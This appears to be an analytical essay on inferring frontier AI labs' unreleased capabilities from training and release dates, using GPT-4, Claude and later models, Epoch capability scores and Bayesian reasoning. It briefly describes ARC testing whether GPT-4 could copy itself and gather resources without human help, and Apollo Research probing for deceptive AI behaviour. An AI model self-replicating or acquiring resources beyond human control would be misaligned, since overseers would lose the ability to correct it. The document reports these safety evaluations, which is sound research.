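# Whether a frontier lab's unreleased capabilities can be inferred from how long ago its last model finished training

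## What happens between the end of training and public release

A company that trains an AI model can use it before anyone else can. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test and adjust a new model for weeks or months before releasing it. During that time, outsiders know little about what it can do. Some people infer from the time since a developer's latest public model finished training that the developer must now have a much better one in private. Whether that follows depends first on what developers do between the end of training and release.

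GPT-4 is a well-documented early case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document about the model, gives August 2022 as the end of training. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, and Guzman (2023) reported the release that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. In its launch post, OpenAI named the first fixed version gpt-4-0314, which matches the release date. GPT-4 existed in some form for about seven months before the public could knowingly use it.

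### What OpenAI did in the seven months

In August 2022 OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 for dangerous or faulty behaviour, a practice known as red teaming. More than 50 experts from fields including biological risk, cybersecurity, law and education tested early versions, and OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and gather money and other resources without human help, and found that the versions it was given were ineffective at this. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might speed up a race between developers. They predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would slow the race.

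OpenAI retrained GPT-4 to imitate example answers written by human trainers. The trainers then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Its predictions became the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. GPT-4 also graded refusals against a written rubric, and those grades provided a further reward. To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a question, list the inventions in its answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. OpenAI then used the first and last answers as a training pair. According to OpenAI, its work on invented facts raised accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%.

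Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI's staff were using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming, but how long they had done so is less clear than later accounts suggest. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems, states that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before release, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) repeats the figure. Pistillo takes it from the system card, where OpenAI described six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Some employees must have had access throughout that period to test the model, but neither the system card nor the launch post gives a date when staff began using it for ordinary work.

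### The stages and how they overlap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building a usable system around the model, deployment, and updates after deployment. These stages overlap in practice, which causes much of the difficulty in dating the end of training.

Labs collect the training data first, which largely determines the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which the data contain little or nothing. GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021, eleven months before the stated end of its training.

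In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, a model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The resulting "base model" has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. OpenAI found that even its expert testers struggled to get the behaviours they were looking for from base GPT-4. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test them before training ends. OpenAI did some of its safety testing on earlier checkpoints, so evaluation of GPT-4 began before August 2022.

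Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and safety training, makes the base model usable. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. In 2023 this stage seemed to add little raw ability. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve GPT-4's exam results and, without deliberate effort, made them worse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. The end of pretraining was a reasonable marker of when GPT-4 acquired most of its abilities, but it is a poorer one for a model built in 2026.

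Internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, can begin before any of this ends. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during late-stage training, and that more and more staff took them up. Some developers add a check before wide internal use. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developer intends). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites this step as an example of internal governance.

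To turn a working model into a product, a developer also has to deal with the cost of running it for millions of people. Developers can reduce this cost through distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Cost reduction is not a separate stage in the six-stage scheme, and it can happen before or after launch. OpenAI planned to optimise GPT-4 after launching it. At launch, it capped the number of messages paying ChatGPT subscribers could send, put outside programmers on a waiting list, and warned that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

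On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, its partner Microsoft confirmed that the preview of its new Bing search engine already ran on the model, which GeekWire described as widely assumed. Fortune (2023) also reported that people who had tried the preview in the previous five weeks had been using an early version of GPT-4 without being told. GPT-4 could also interpret images, but after the release OpenAI at first gave that ability to only one partner.

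### Which date counts as "finished"

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. This most likely refers to the end of pretraining, although OpenAI did not use that word. Some post-training must have happened at least three months later. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to avoid false statements partly with answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong, and ChatGPT opened to the public only on 30 November 2022, according to Stix and colleagues.

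That leaves several defensible starting points for measuring how long GPT-4 waited:

| Event | Date | Time before 14 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated end of training, most likely of pretraining | August 2022 | about 7 months |
| Earliest possible post-training on flagged ChatGPT answers | 30 November 2022 | 3½ months |
| Early version running in the Bing preview | about 7 February 2023 | 5 weeks |
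| Internal adversarial testing of the launch version | 10 March 2023 | 4 days |

The choice of end date matters because the model changed after pretraining. ARC never had access to the version that OpenAI released, and OpenAI acknowledged that this version had improvements relevant to ARC's tests. It could handle longer texts and, in some cases, solved problems better. This seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's remark that human feedback did not improve exam results, though both can be true if the improvement came from other changes. The GPT-4 of August 2022 was less truthful and probably somewhat less capable than the one the public received. A developer that dates its next model from the final checkpoint will appear to release much faster than one that dates it from the end of pretraining, even if both work at the same speed.

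### Months and capability

Release lag, elapsed time and the capability gap are easy to confuse. Release lag is the time from the end of a model's training, or from its first internal use, to its public release. Elapsed time is the time since the developer's latest public model finished training, and it keeps growing until the next release. The capability gap is how much better the developer's best internal model is than its best public one, on some stated measure.

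The same delay between training and release can correspond to a large capability gap on one task and a small one on another. On 13 March 2023, GPT-4 had been trained but unreleased for about seven months, and the obvious public comparison was the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference could be subtle in casual conversation.

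### Unreleased models and internally deployed ones

An unreleased model is available only to its developer and perhaps a few outside testers or partners. An internally deployed model is one the developer uses for real work. GPT-4 was both for part of the winter of 2022–23. After its public launch, OpenAI's programmers could keep using it, so a released model can also be internally deployed. A checkpoint that only the evaluation team has used is unreleased but not internally deployed.

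Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Pistillo adapts that definition to cover many arrangements, in which the exclusivity may be temporary or last for the system's whole life. Charnock and colleagues reject the exclusivity requirement. They consider a model internally deployed if it performs "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining the developer's core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. They reserve the term "unreleased models" for those to which outsiders have little or no access.

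Charnock and colleagues argue that most safety questions about internal use (how much autonomy the model has, who checks its work) do not depend on whether customers can buy the model. This also bears on what developers should have to report. Their separation of internal use from public availability is more useful for judging hidden capabilities, though their list of tasks is narrow. It would probably include GPT-4's help in evaluating AI outputs but not its work for OpenAI's sales team. If a company is reported to rely heavily on internally deployed AI, the exclusive definition implies that it has a private model, whereas under Charnock and colleagues' definition the AI may be a product that anyone can subscribe to.

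### The inference, premise by premise

With the terms separated, the argument from dates runs like this:

1. The developer's latest public model finished training long ago.
2. The developer has kept working since then.
3. Its progress has continued at the earlier pace.
4. The results already exist as working models, and the developer is holding them back.
5. Therefore the developer has something far more advanced than anything the public can use.

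The dates show that GPT-4 had finished training, in OpenAI's sense of the word, about seven months before its release. In December 2022, while the public was trying out ChatGPT, it would have been correct to guess that OpenAI already had a markedly stronger model. That model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. From then on, the same guess would have been about a successor to GPT-4, and the seven months show only that OpenAI had had time to begin one.

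A frontier developer clearly keeps working after a training run, but it is harder to know what it works on. Nearly all the work OpenAI described from the months between GPT-4's training and its release was on GPT-4 itself: testing it, retraining it, and building filters and monitoring around it. OpenAI did not disclose in the system card or the launch post how it divided its staff and chips between GPT-4 and whatever came next.

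A release date doesn't show whether progress has kept its earlier pace, and OpenAI's history suggests that the pace was uneven. OpenAI says it spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division. It trained GPT-3.5 as a test of the new system about a year before GPT-4's launch, so roughly in March 2022, and had finished training GPT-4 by August. The pace over those five months would look very different from the pace over the whole two years. Progress may be smoother now that post-training matters more, since a developer can improve a model without pretraining a new one. But the developer can also release those improvements as updates, which closes the gap between its internal and public capabilities again.

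The claim that a developer is holding back better models needs separate evidence that the models exist and that the developer is withholding them. A successor may exist only as a half-trained checkpoint, or as a base model that even experts find hard to use. OpenAI did delay GPT-4 partly on purpose, and it gave the fear of a race between developers as one reason for its six months of safety work. But for much of that time OpenAI was still fixing GPT-4 and had no finished product to withhold.

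The dates give the least support to the "far more advanced" part of the conclusion. They show only how many months have passed. Converting months into capability requires a measure of capability, a rate of progress on that measure, and some reason to think the rate held inside the company during the months outsiders could not see.

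## What elapsed time alone can and cannot show

A developer can have a finished successor in private only if it has had time to train one. After a model finishes pretraining, the developer usually pauses before the next large run to gather data, install chips or try out designs at small scale. The run itself then takes weeks or months. A finished successor therefore requires that

elapsed time > pause before the next run + length of that run

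and that the run succeeded. Post-training takes more time before the result is much use to anyone. If the developer has published an end-of-training date, an outsider knows the elapsed time, and can estimate the length of a run from other models. The pause is usually invisible from outside, and so is the outcome of the run.

The condition applies only to newly pretrained models. Post-training can still give a developer a small lead in unreleased capabilities when there has been no time for a new pretraining run.

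### How long a training run takes

The research institute Epoch AI studied 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch also calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

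*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues that there is a limit to how long a training run should last. It considers a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline for delivering a model. The developer can start early and train for longer, or wait and buy better chips for the same money. If chips improve exponentially at a yearly rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T gets an amount of computation proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years.

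With Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of 0.281 a year for hardware improvement, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait before starting, and including their improvement rate of 0.541 shortens the best length to 1.2 years. Including growing budgets as well shortens it to six and a half months. Epoch later applied the same reasoning to newer estimates and arrived at a limit of about nine months. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of three, the combined exponential growth rate is about 1.4 a year and the best run lasts 8.6 months.

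These limits are rough. New chips arrive in generations, so waiting an extra month often gains a developer nothing, and a company that owns its chips can reuse them for the next model. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fit developers who rent a small share of a cloud provider's chips. They add that hardware failures and bugs tend to make real runs shorter.

The estimates still help in judging a long silence. Once nine months have passed, a developer that started its next run immediately would probably have finished it. After that, the length of the run matters much less than how long the developer waited to start it, and OpenAI has twice waited far longer to start a major run than such a run is likely to last.

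### The silence after GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. GPT-4's training seems to have taken about six months, so it would have started around February 2022. The GPT-3.5 test run, from around March 2022, fits that start date or a slightly later one.

In January 2022, 20 months after GPT-3 was published and longer after its training ended, OpenAI apparently had no finished successor and had not begun the run that produced GPT-4. Twenty months was enough time for two consecutive nine-month training runs, but OpenAI had spent much of it selling access to GPT-3 and rebuilding its training systems.

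OpenAI may also have tried a larger model in those years and dropped it. No public evidence shows whether it did, and outsiders could not have distinguished a dropped model from no model. Either way, anyone who took the long gap as evidence that GPT-4 was finished would have been wrong for most of that time.

### Converting months into capability

If a successor does exist, an outsider needs a scale and a rate of improvement to estimate how much better it is. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scores 125.8, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Its separate analysis gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

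If a developer's progress is steady, elapsed time puts a ceiling on its capability gap:

largest possible gap = yearly rate of progress × years elapsed

| Elapsed time | At 8 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 7 months | 4.7 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| 15 months | 10.0 | 17.5 | 18.8 |

A developer reaches this ceiling only if it has a usable model that reflects everything it has learned to date. Its newest usable checkpoint normally predates some of that knowledge. If the public model finished training 12 months ago and the newest usable internal checkpoint is four months old, the gap is eight months of progress, or about 9 to 10 points at the recent rate. The gap is smaller if the developer has updated the public model since it finished training. If the next run is only half done, the usable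 checkpoint may be little more than an improved version of the public model.

#### Why the average rate misleads

Epoch AI's trend follows the best public model from any company, dated by its release. Individual developers advance less evenly. Epoch scores Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 149.6. Opus 4.6 followed ten weeks later with 155.6, a gain of 5.9 points, and Opus 4.7 added only 0.8 ten weeks after that. At the trend's average rate, each interval would have brought a gain of a little under 3 points, which is about half the first gain and more than three times the second.

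The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 152.3 to 163.1, which is wider than the gain expected from half a year of progress. An estimated private lead of three points is therefore hard to distinguish from no lead, even if the unreleased model exists.

When releases come quickly, a large gap has less time to develop. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 seven weeks later. At the average rate, scores rise about 2 points in seven weeks, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4. Seven weeks is the time between releases, and the time since GPT-5.4 finished training would be longer. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but it is a poor guide to the usual wait between major advances because the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

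#### When the ceiling fails

A new method can create a much larger gap than the elapsed time would suggest. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its general-purpose model, on 20 November 2024, and Epoch AI scores that version at 129.3. Four weeks later OpenAI released o1, which scores 142.7 in Epoch AI's trend data. The 13.4-point difference equals about 11 months of progress at the recent rate.

OpenAI appeared to make 11 months of progress in four weeks because it was developing two kinds of model at once, and one was improving much faster. o1 was a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, while GPT-4o was not. Epoch finds that models without this kind of reasoning have gained 6 points a year since September 2024, less than half the rate of the frontier as a whole.

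In early September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, an outsider would have had little chance of using dates to predict the jump in scores. The best public estimate of the earlier pace would have been about 8 points a year. One of the new models, o1-preview, scored 7.1 points more than the original GPT-4o from that May, a gain that would take nearly 11 months at that pace. Unless GPT-4o had finished training by about October 2023, OpenAI's private lead was already above the ceiling implied by that pace.

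AI-accelerated research could also push unreleased capabilities above the ceiling. If a developer's unreleased model speeds up its researchers, the developer improves its next model faster than its past releases would suggest. For example, a hypothetical developer advancing at 14 points a year gains 7 points in six months, but 10.5 if its pace doubles for the last three months.

Public data can reveal an acceleration in AI progress only after the resulting models come out. Epoch AI tests for one using four measures, including its own index, the ECI, and the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Epoch AI finds a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024. It notes that the ECI began rising faster at roughly the time reasoning models appeared and developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. That timing fits a change of method better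 than it fits AI speeding up research, though the two can happen together.

The ceiling therefore holds only if the developer has found no better method and is not working faster than before, and an outsider cannot check either condition from dates. When both conditions are met, a short elapsed time is good evidence against a large gap. A long elapsed time allows for a large gap but does not make one likely.

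### OpenAI in November 2023

By November 2023, 15 months had passed since GPT-4 finished training. On the 13th, the Financial Times published an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company was working on GPT-5. He gave no release date, according to SiliconANGLE's account of the interview, *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). Many people would have concluded that OpenAI already had a far better model, and enough time had passed for that to be possible.

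At the pace before April 2024, 15 months of progress would add at most 10 points, so an unreleased model could score about 136. At the recent pace, the same period would add 17.5 to 18.8 points, so the model could score 143 to 145. OpenAI did not release a model near that level until o1 in December 2024.

#### When the next run began

Altman had already made several statements suggesting that OpenAI had no finished successor to GPT-4. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he responded in April that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, but was not training GPT-5 and would not "for some time". In June he still described GPT-5 as nowhere close.

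Altman was more specific in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he says that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. To finish by mid-November, a run as long as GPT-4's apparently was would have had to start by mid-May, and a three-month run by mid-August, which was still within the six months he had ruled out. If Altman was telling the truth and OpenAI kept to its plans, it did not have a finished GPT-5 when the Financial Times interview came out.

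Altman's wording left room for the company to be training other models that it did not intend to call GPT-5, and he had an interest in reassuring senators. His testimony also shows how easily dates get mixed up. He told one senator that GPT-4's training had ended in 2021, apparently meaning that its training data ended then. Anyone who counted from that date would have added about 11 months to the elapsed time.

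Stronger evidence came in May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced in a notice about a new safety committee that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". This was about 21 months after GPT-4 finished training and six months after Altman had confirmed work on GPT-5, so "working on" a model evidently included a good deal of preparation. In the November interview, he said that GPT-5 would need more data and that chips were scarce, both plausible reasons for a delay.

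OpenAI did not name the model it had begun training, which may have become GPT-4.5 rather than GPT-5. Its notice also does not rule out other large training runs in between. Still, the notice is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had finished its next major model by November 2023. Even after a run starts, its length is hard to predict. Fortune (2025) recalled reports from late 2024 that OpenAI's new model was behind schedule and costing more than expected.

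#### A failed project in the interval

In October 2023, The Information reported that OpenAI had spent part of those 15 months on a model called Arrakis. According to the report, work began around the time ChatGPT took off in late 2022, and OpenAI had abandoned the launch by the middle of 2023. The model had not run as efficiently as the company expected. *OpenAI’s winning streak falters with reported failure of ‘Arrakis’ project* (Meyer, 2023) presented the reported failure as an exception to OpenAI's run of successes.

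OpenAI meant Arrakis to match GPT-4 at a lower running cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model* explains that the model used a "sparse" design, in which only part of the network works on each input. Training began in spring 2023, but the team soon found the results inadequate, and OpenAI's leadership ended the project after a month of adjustments. The design had worked in early tests but failed in the larger model, for reasons that remain unclear.

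After GPT-4, OpenAI put some of its work into Arrakis, a model it never released because it did not work well enough. Had Arrakis succeeded, it would have made ChatGPT cheaper to run without necessarily making OpenAI's best model more capable. Much of a developer's work between major models may similarly fail or only lower running costs, but anyone who infers capabilities from elapsed time counts all of it as progress.

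#### What OpenAI released later

Later releases offer a way to test the inference in hindsight. If OpenAI had a much better model in November 2023, it would probably have released that model, or something based on it, within the following year. The scores that Epoch AI has since assigned to OpenAI's models allow a comparison:

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
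| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 3.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.9 | 10.1 |

If OpenAI took about seven months to release a model, as it did with GPT-4, a model finished by mid-November 2023 would have come out by mid-June 2024. GPT-4o came out in that period and scored only 3 points higher than GPT-4. OpenAI may well have finished GPT-4o after November, so the best model it had in mid-November may have been less than 3 points ahead of GPT-4.

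o1-preview came very close to the 10-point gain that the older rate of progress allowed. It would be tempting to treat it as the hidden model, but it came out ten months after the interview. OpenAI would have had to hold it for three months longer than GPT-4, and its gain came with a change of method. Some of the research behind it may have existed by November 2023, when rumours about a project called Q* began to circulate. An early research result is still a long way from a finished model.

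A serious weakness of the test is that it counts only models that reach the public. A developer might build a strong model, find it too expensive to run and release a smaller one distilled from it, or keep the strong model for its own use. Either way, its later releases would understate what it had. Epoch AI lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and has no ECI score for it. The index also measures only certain abilities, so a model that is cheaper, faster or better at some task outside the benchmarks may show little or no gain.

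For November 2023, the release record at least agrees with Altman's testimony and OpenAI's May 2024 announcement. A finished, much stronger model that OpenAI neither released nor built on for most of a year would be an unnatural explanation for all three. OpenAI probably had improvements to GPT-4 and promising research, and perhaps a private lead of a few points.

### How far a long silence should move a reader

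A developer that has finished a better model may stay silent until it releases the model, but a developer whose run failed, is late, or has not started is silent too. The chance that a silent developer has an unreleased better model depends on how likely it is to have finished one by now and how likely that model is to still be unreleased.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them. Let p be the chance that the developer has finished a much better model, judged before checking whether it has released one. Let q be the chance that it would still be keeping such a model private. If it has no such model, silence is certain. After a silence, the chance that a finished model is hidden is

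(p × q) ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that, as time passes, a developer is more likely to have finished a successor and to have released it.

| Months since the public model finished training | Chance of a finished successor (p) | Chance it is still private (q) | Chance of a hidden successor, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
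| 3 | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 30% | 70% | 23% |
| 15 | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 24 | 70% | 15% | 26% |

The probability that a developer has an unreleased model rises a lot over the first nine months, because training one takes time. It then levels off, and by 24 months it has begun to fall. A developer with a working model would probably have released it by then, so continued silence increasingly suggests trouble or delay.

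The reader at 15 months initially put the chance that the developer had finished a successor at 50%. Suppose the other 50% divides into a 30% chance of a failed or late run and a 20% chance that no run had started. After the silence, the chance of a hidden success falls to 29%, while the chance of a failed or late run rises to 43% and the chance that no run had started rises to 29% (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

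The result depends heavily on how willing the developer is to hold back a finished model. If the chance that a finished model would still be private at 15 months is 80% instead of 40%, the chance of a hidden success rises to 44%, which is still below the reader's initial 50%. Silence alone can never raise that chance above p, because a developer with nothing to release is at least as likely to be silent as one with a finished model.

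More specific evidence can move the estimate much further. Suppose the developer's chief executive testifies that the company has not begun training a successor, and the reader thinks such testimony is five times as likely if no finished successor exists as if one does. The 29% estimate then falls to about 7%. A credible report that staff were already using a much stronger model could move the estimate just as far in the other direction.

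## How long finished models have waited before release

The chance that a finished model is still private depends on how long developers usually wait before releasing one. People in online discussions often assume that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training in 2022, which is close to that figure, but one model from that year is weak evidence that the assumption holds in 2026.

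### The documented cases

Few developers announce when a model finished training. Apart from GPT-4, the clearest early case is Anthropic's first Claude. Anthropic says it trained the first version in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing Claude in March 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was trained "9-12 months ago".

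In late March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud. Altman told staff to expect it in "a few weeks". Spud appears to have become GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to paying subscribers on 23 April (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*).

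Most other dates come from outside testers. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published access dates for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and checked some by hand. One is easy to confirm because Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a statement from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, that it received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the later date comes from the list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

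The earliest firm date for GPT-6 Astra is 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described results from internal tests "over the past few days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the release began on 3 September.

| Model | Dated event before release | Release date | Lag | Source | What the first date measures |
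|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (first version) | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | 9 to 12 months | Anthropic | Training |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 7 months | OpenAI | End of training, most likely pretraining |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2½ months | miclchen | First outside access to snapshots |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Late January to late April 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months | Amodei | Training, stage not stated |
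| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days | miclchen | METR's first access |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days | miclchen | METR's first checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days | Anthropic, miclchen | UK AISI's access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 (METR's report) | At least 15 days | miclchen, METR | METR's first checkpoint |
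| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days | miclchen | Start of UK AISI's tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days | miclchen | First checkpoint given to Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | At least 30 days, if it was Spud | The Decoder, Goldman | Report that pretraining had finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | OpenAI, Semafor | Internal test results |

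The lags in the table are measured from different starting points, so the same model could have a lag of seven months from the end of pretraining and seven days from a tester's first access.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei's remark is too imprecise to give an exact lag. Simon Willison (2025) linked to the essay on 29 January 2025, in a blog post also titled *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Counting back 9 to 12 months from that day gives a date between late January and late April 2024.

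Anthropic had released two models under the name. The original came out in June 2024 and an upgraded version on 22 October. UK AISI and US AISI, its American counterpart, tested the upgraded version before release. That leaves four possible lags:

| Version | If training ended in late April 2024 | If training ended in late January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2024 | about 2 months | about 5 months |
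| Upgraded, October 2024 | about 6 months | about 9 months |

Amodei probably meant the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which points to June 2024. The upgraded version came out in October, 19 months after GPT-4. Some doubt remains because he also writes that Sonnet "remains notably ahead" of a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in January 2025 Anthropic would naturally have used the upgraded version for that comparison.

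The phrase "9-12 months ago" could mean a rough date or the period over which training ran. Willison reads it as a period, from about January to April 2024. Training would then have ended in late April, and the original Sonnet would have been released about two months later. Willison also notes that Sonnet's self-reported knowledge cutoff is April 2024, which puzzled him because he would expect the cutoff to fall at the start of training. Self-reported cutoffs are weak evidence, but if this one is right, training cannot have ended in January.

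Amodei had a reason to place the training early. He was arguing that DeepSeek's model, trained in November and December 2024, was no great surprise because it was close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. His argument didn't require him to specify the version or the stage of training. The best reading of his remark is a wait of two to five months, with the lower end somewhat more likely.

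### Testers' access dates as minimum lags

A developer must have a working model by the day an outside tester receives it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, according to miclchen's timeline. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) confirms that this testing took place before deployment. A working version of GPT-5 therefore existed at least four weeks before the public could use it.

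The true wait can be far longer than this minimum. METR gained access to o1-preview nine days before its release, but Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* puts the time OpenAI kept o1 secret at ten months. Redwood is an AI safety research organisation with no official role at OpenAI, so its figure needs checking. Even if the true figure were five months, those nine days would be only a small fraction of the wait.

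Testers often receive an unfinished version, so the time between the end of post-training and release could be shorter than the time testers had access. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers snapshots from "different stages of training", so training continued during some of those two and a half months. The difference between unfinished and final versions may matter little for Claude Sonnet 4.5, since Anthropic found no significant differences between the shared snapshots and the final model in the behaviour that the outside organisations studied.

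Developers also choose when to give testers access. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems, decided not to formally assess that model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 20 business days before release, while UK AISI had Sonnet 4.5 for five. These short windows are evidence of hurried testing, but they don't help much in estimating when the models finished training.

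Testers may also need the developer's approval for what they publish. METR (2026) evaluated the final checkpoint of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

The date of first internal use would be more informative. Anthropic's staff used early snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 "throughout late-stage training", many of them for ordinary programming. They submitted hundreds of observations about its behaviour, which suggests that internal use lasted longer than UK AISI's seven days. Pistillo adds that developers also appear to have used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. None of these accounts says when internal use began.

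### Models missing from the record

Only released models have a release lag, so a list of these lags leaves out models still awaiting release and those that a developer abandoned, such as OpenAI's Arrakis. Amodei writes that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that are "not yet ready", or that need more than one attempt.

A small fictional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose nine models have finished training:

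| Fictional model | Outcome so far | Months waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | Released | 1 |
| B | Released | 2 |
| C | Released | 3 |
| D | Released | 4 |
| E | Released | 6 |
| F | Still waiting | 5 so far |
| G | Still waiting | 8 so far |
| H | Abandoned | Never released |
| I | Abandoned | Never released |

An outsider who sees only the five released models finds a median wait of 3 months. Adding F and G raises the median to 4 months, however long they eventually take. If the abandoned models, H and I, are counted as waiting forever, the median for all nine is between 5 and 6 months. Someone estimating when a working product will come out can ignore the abandoned models, but they matter to someone asking whether a developer has an unreleased model, because they may still exist and be useful inside the company.

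Leaving out unreleased models also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose six models all finish training on 1 July and wait one, two, three, four, five and six months for release. A list compiled on 1 October contains only the first three, with a median wait of 2 months. By January all six are out and the median is 3½ months. On any such list, the typical wait for the most recent models will therefore seem shorter than it is, even if developers have not changed their habits.

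Statisticians call F and G censored observations because only the minimum length of each wait is known. They can correct for censoring if they know when each waiting model finished training, but developers seldom publish that date before release.

Comparisons of model capability also leave out unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch warns that the true gap is probably larger whenever closed developers have better unreleased models.

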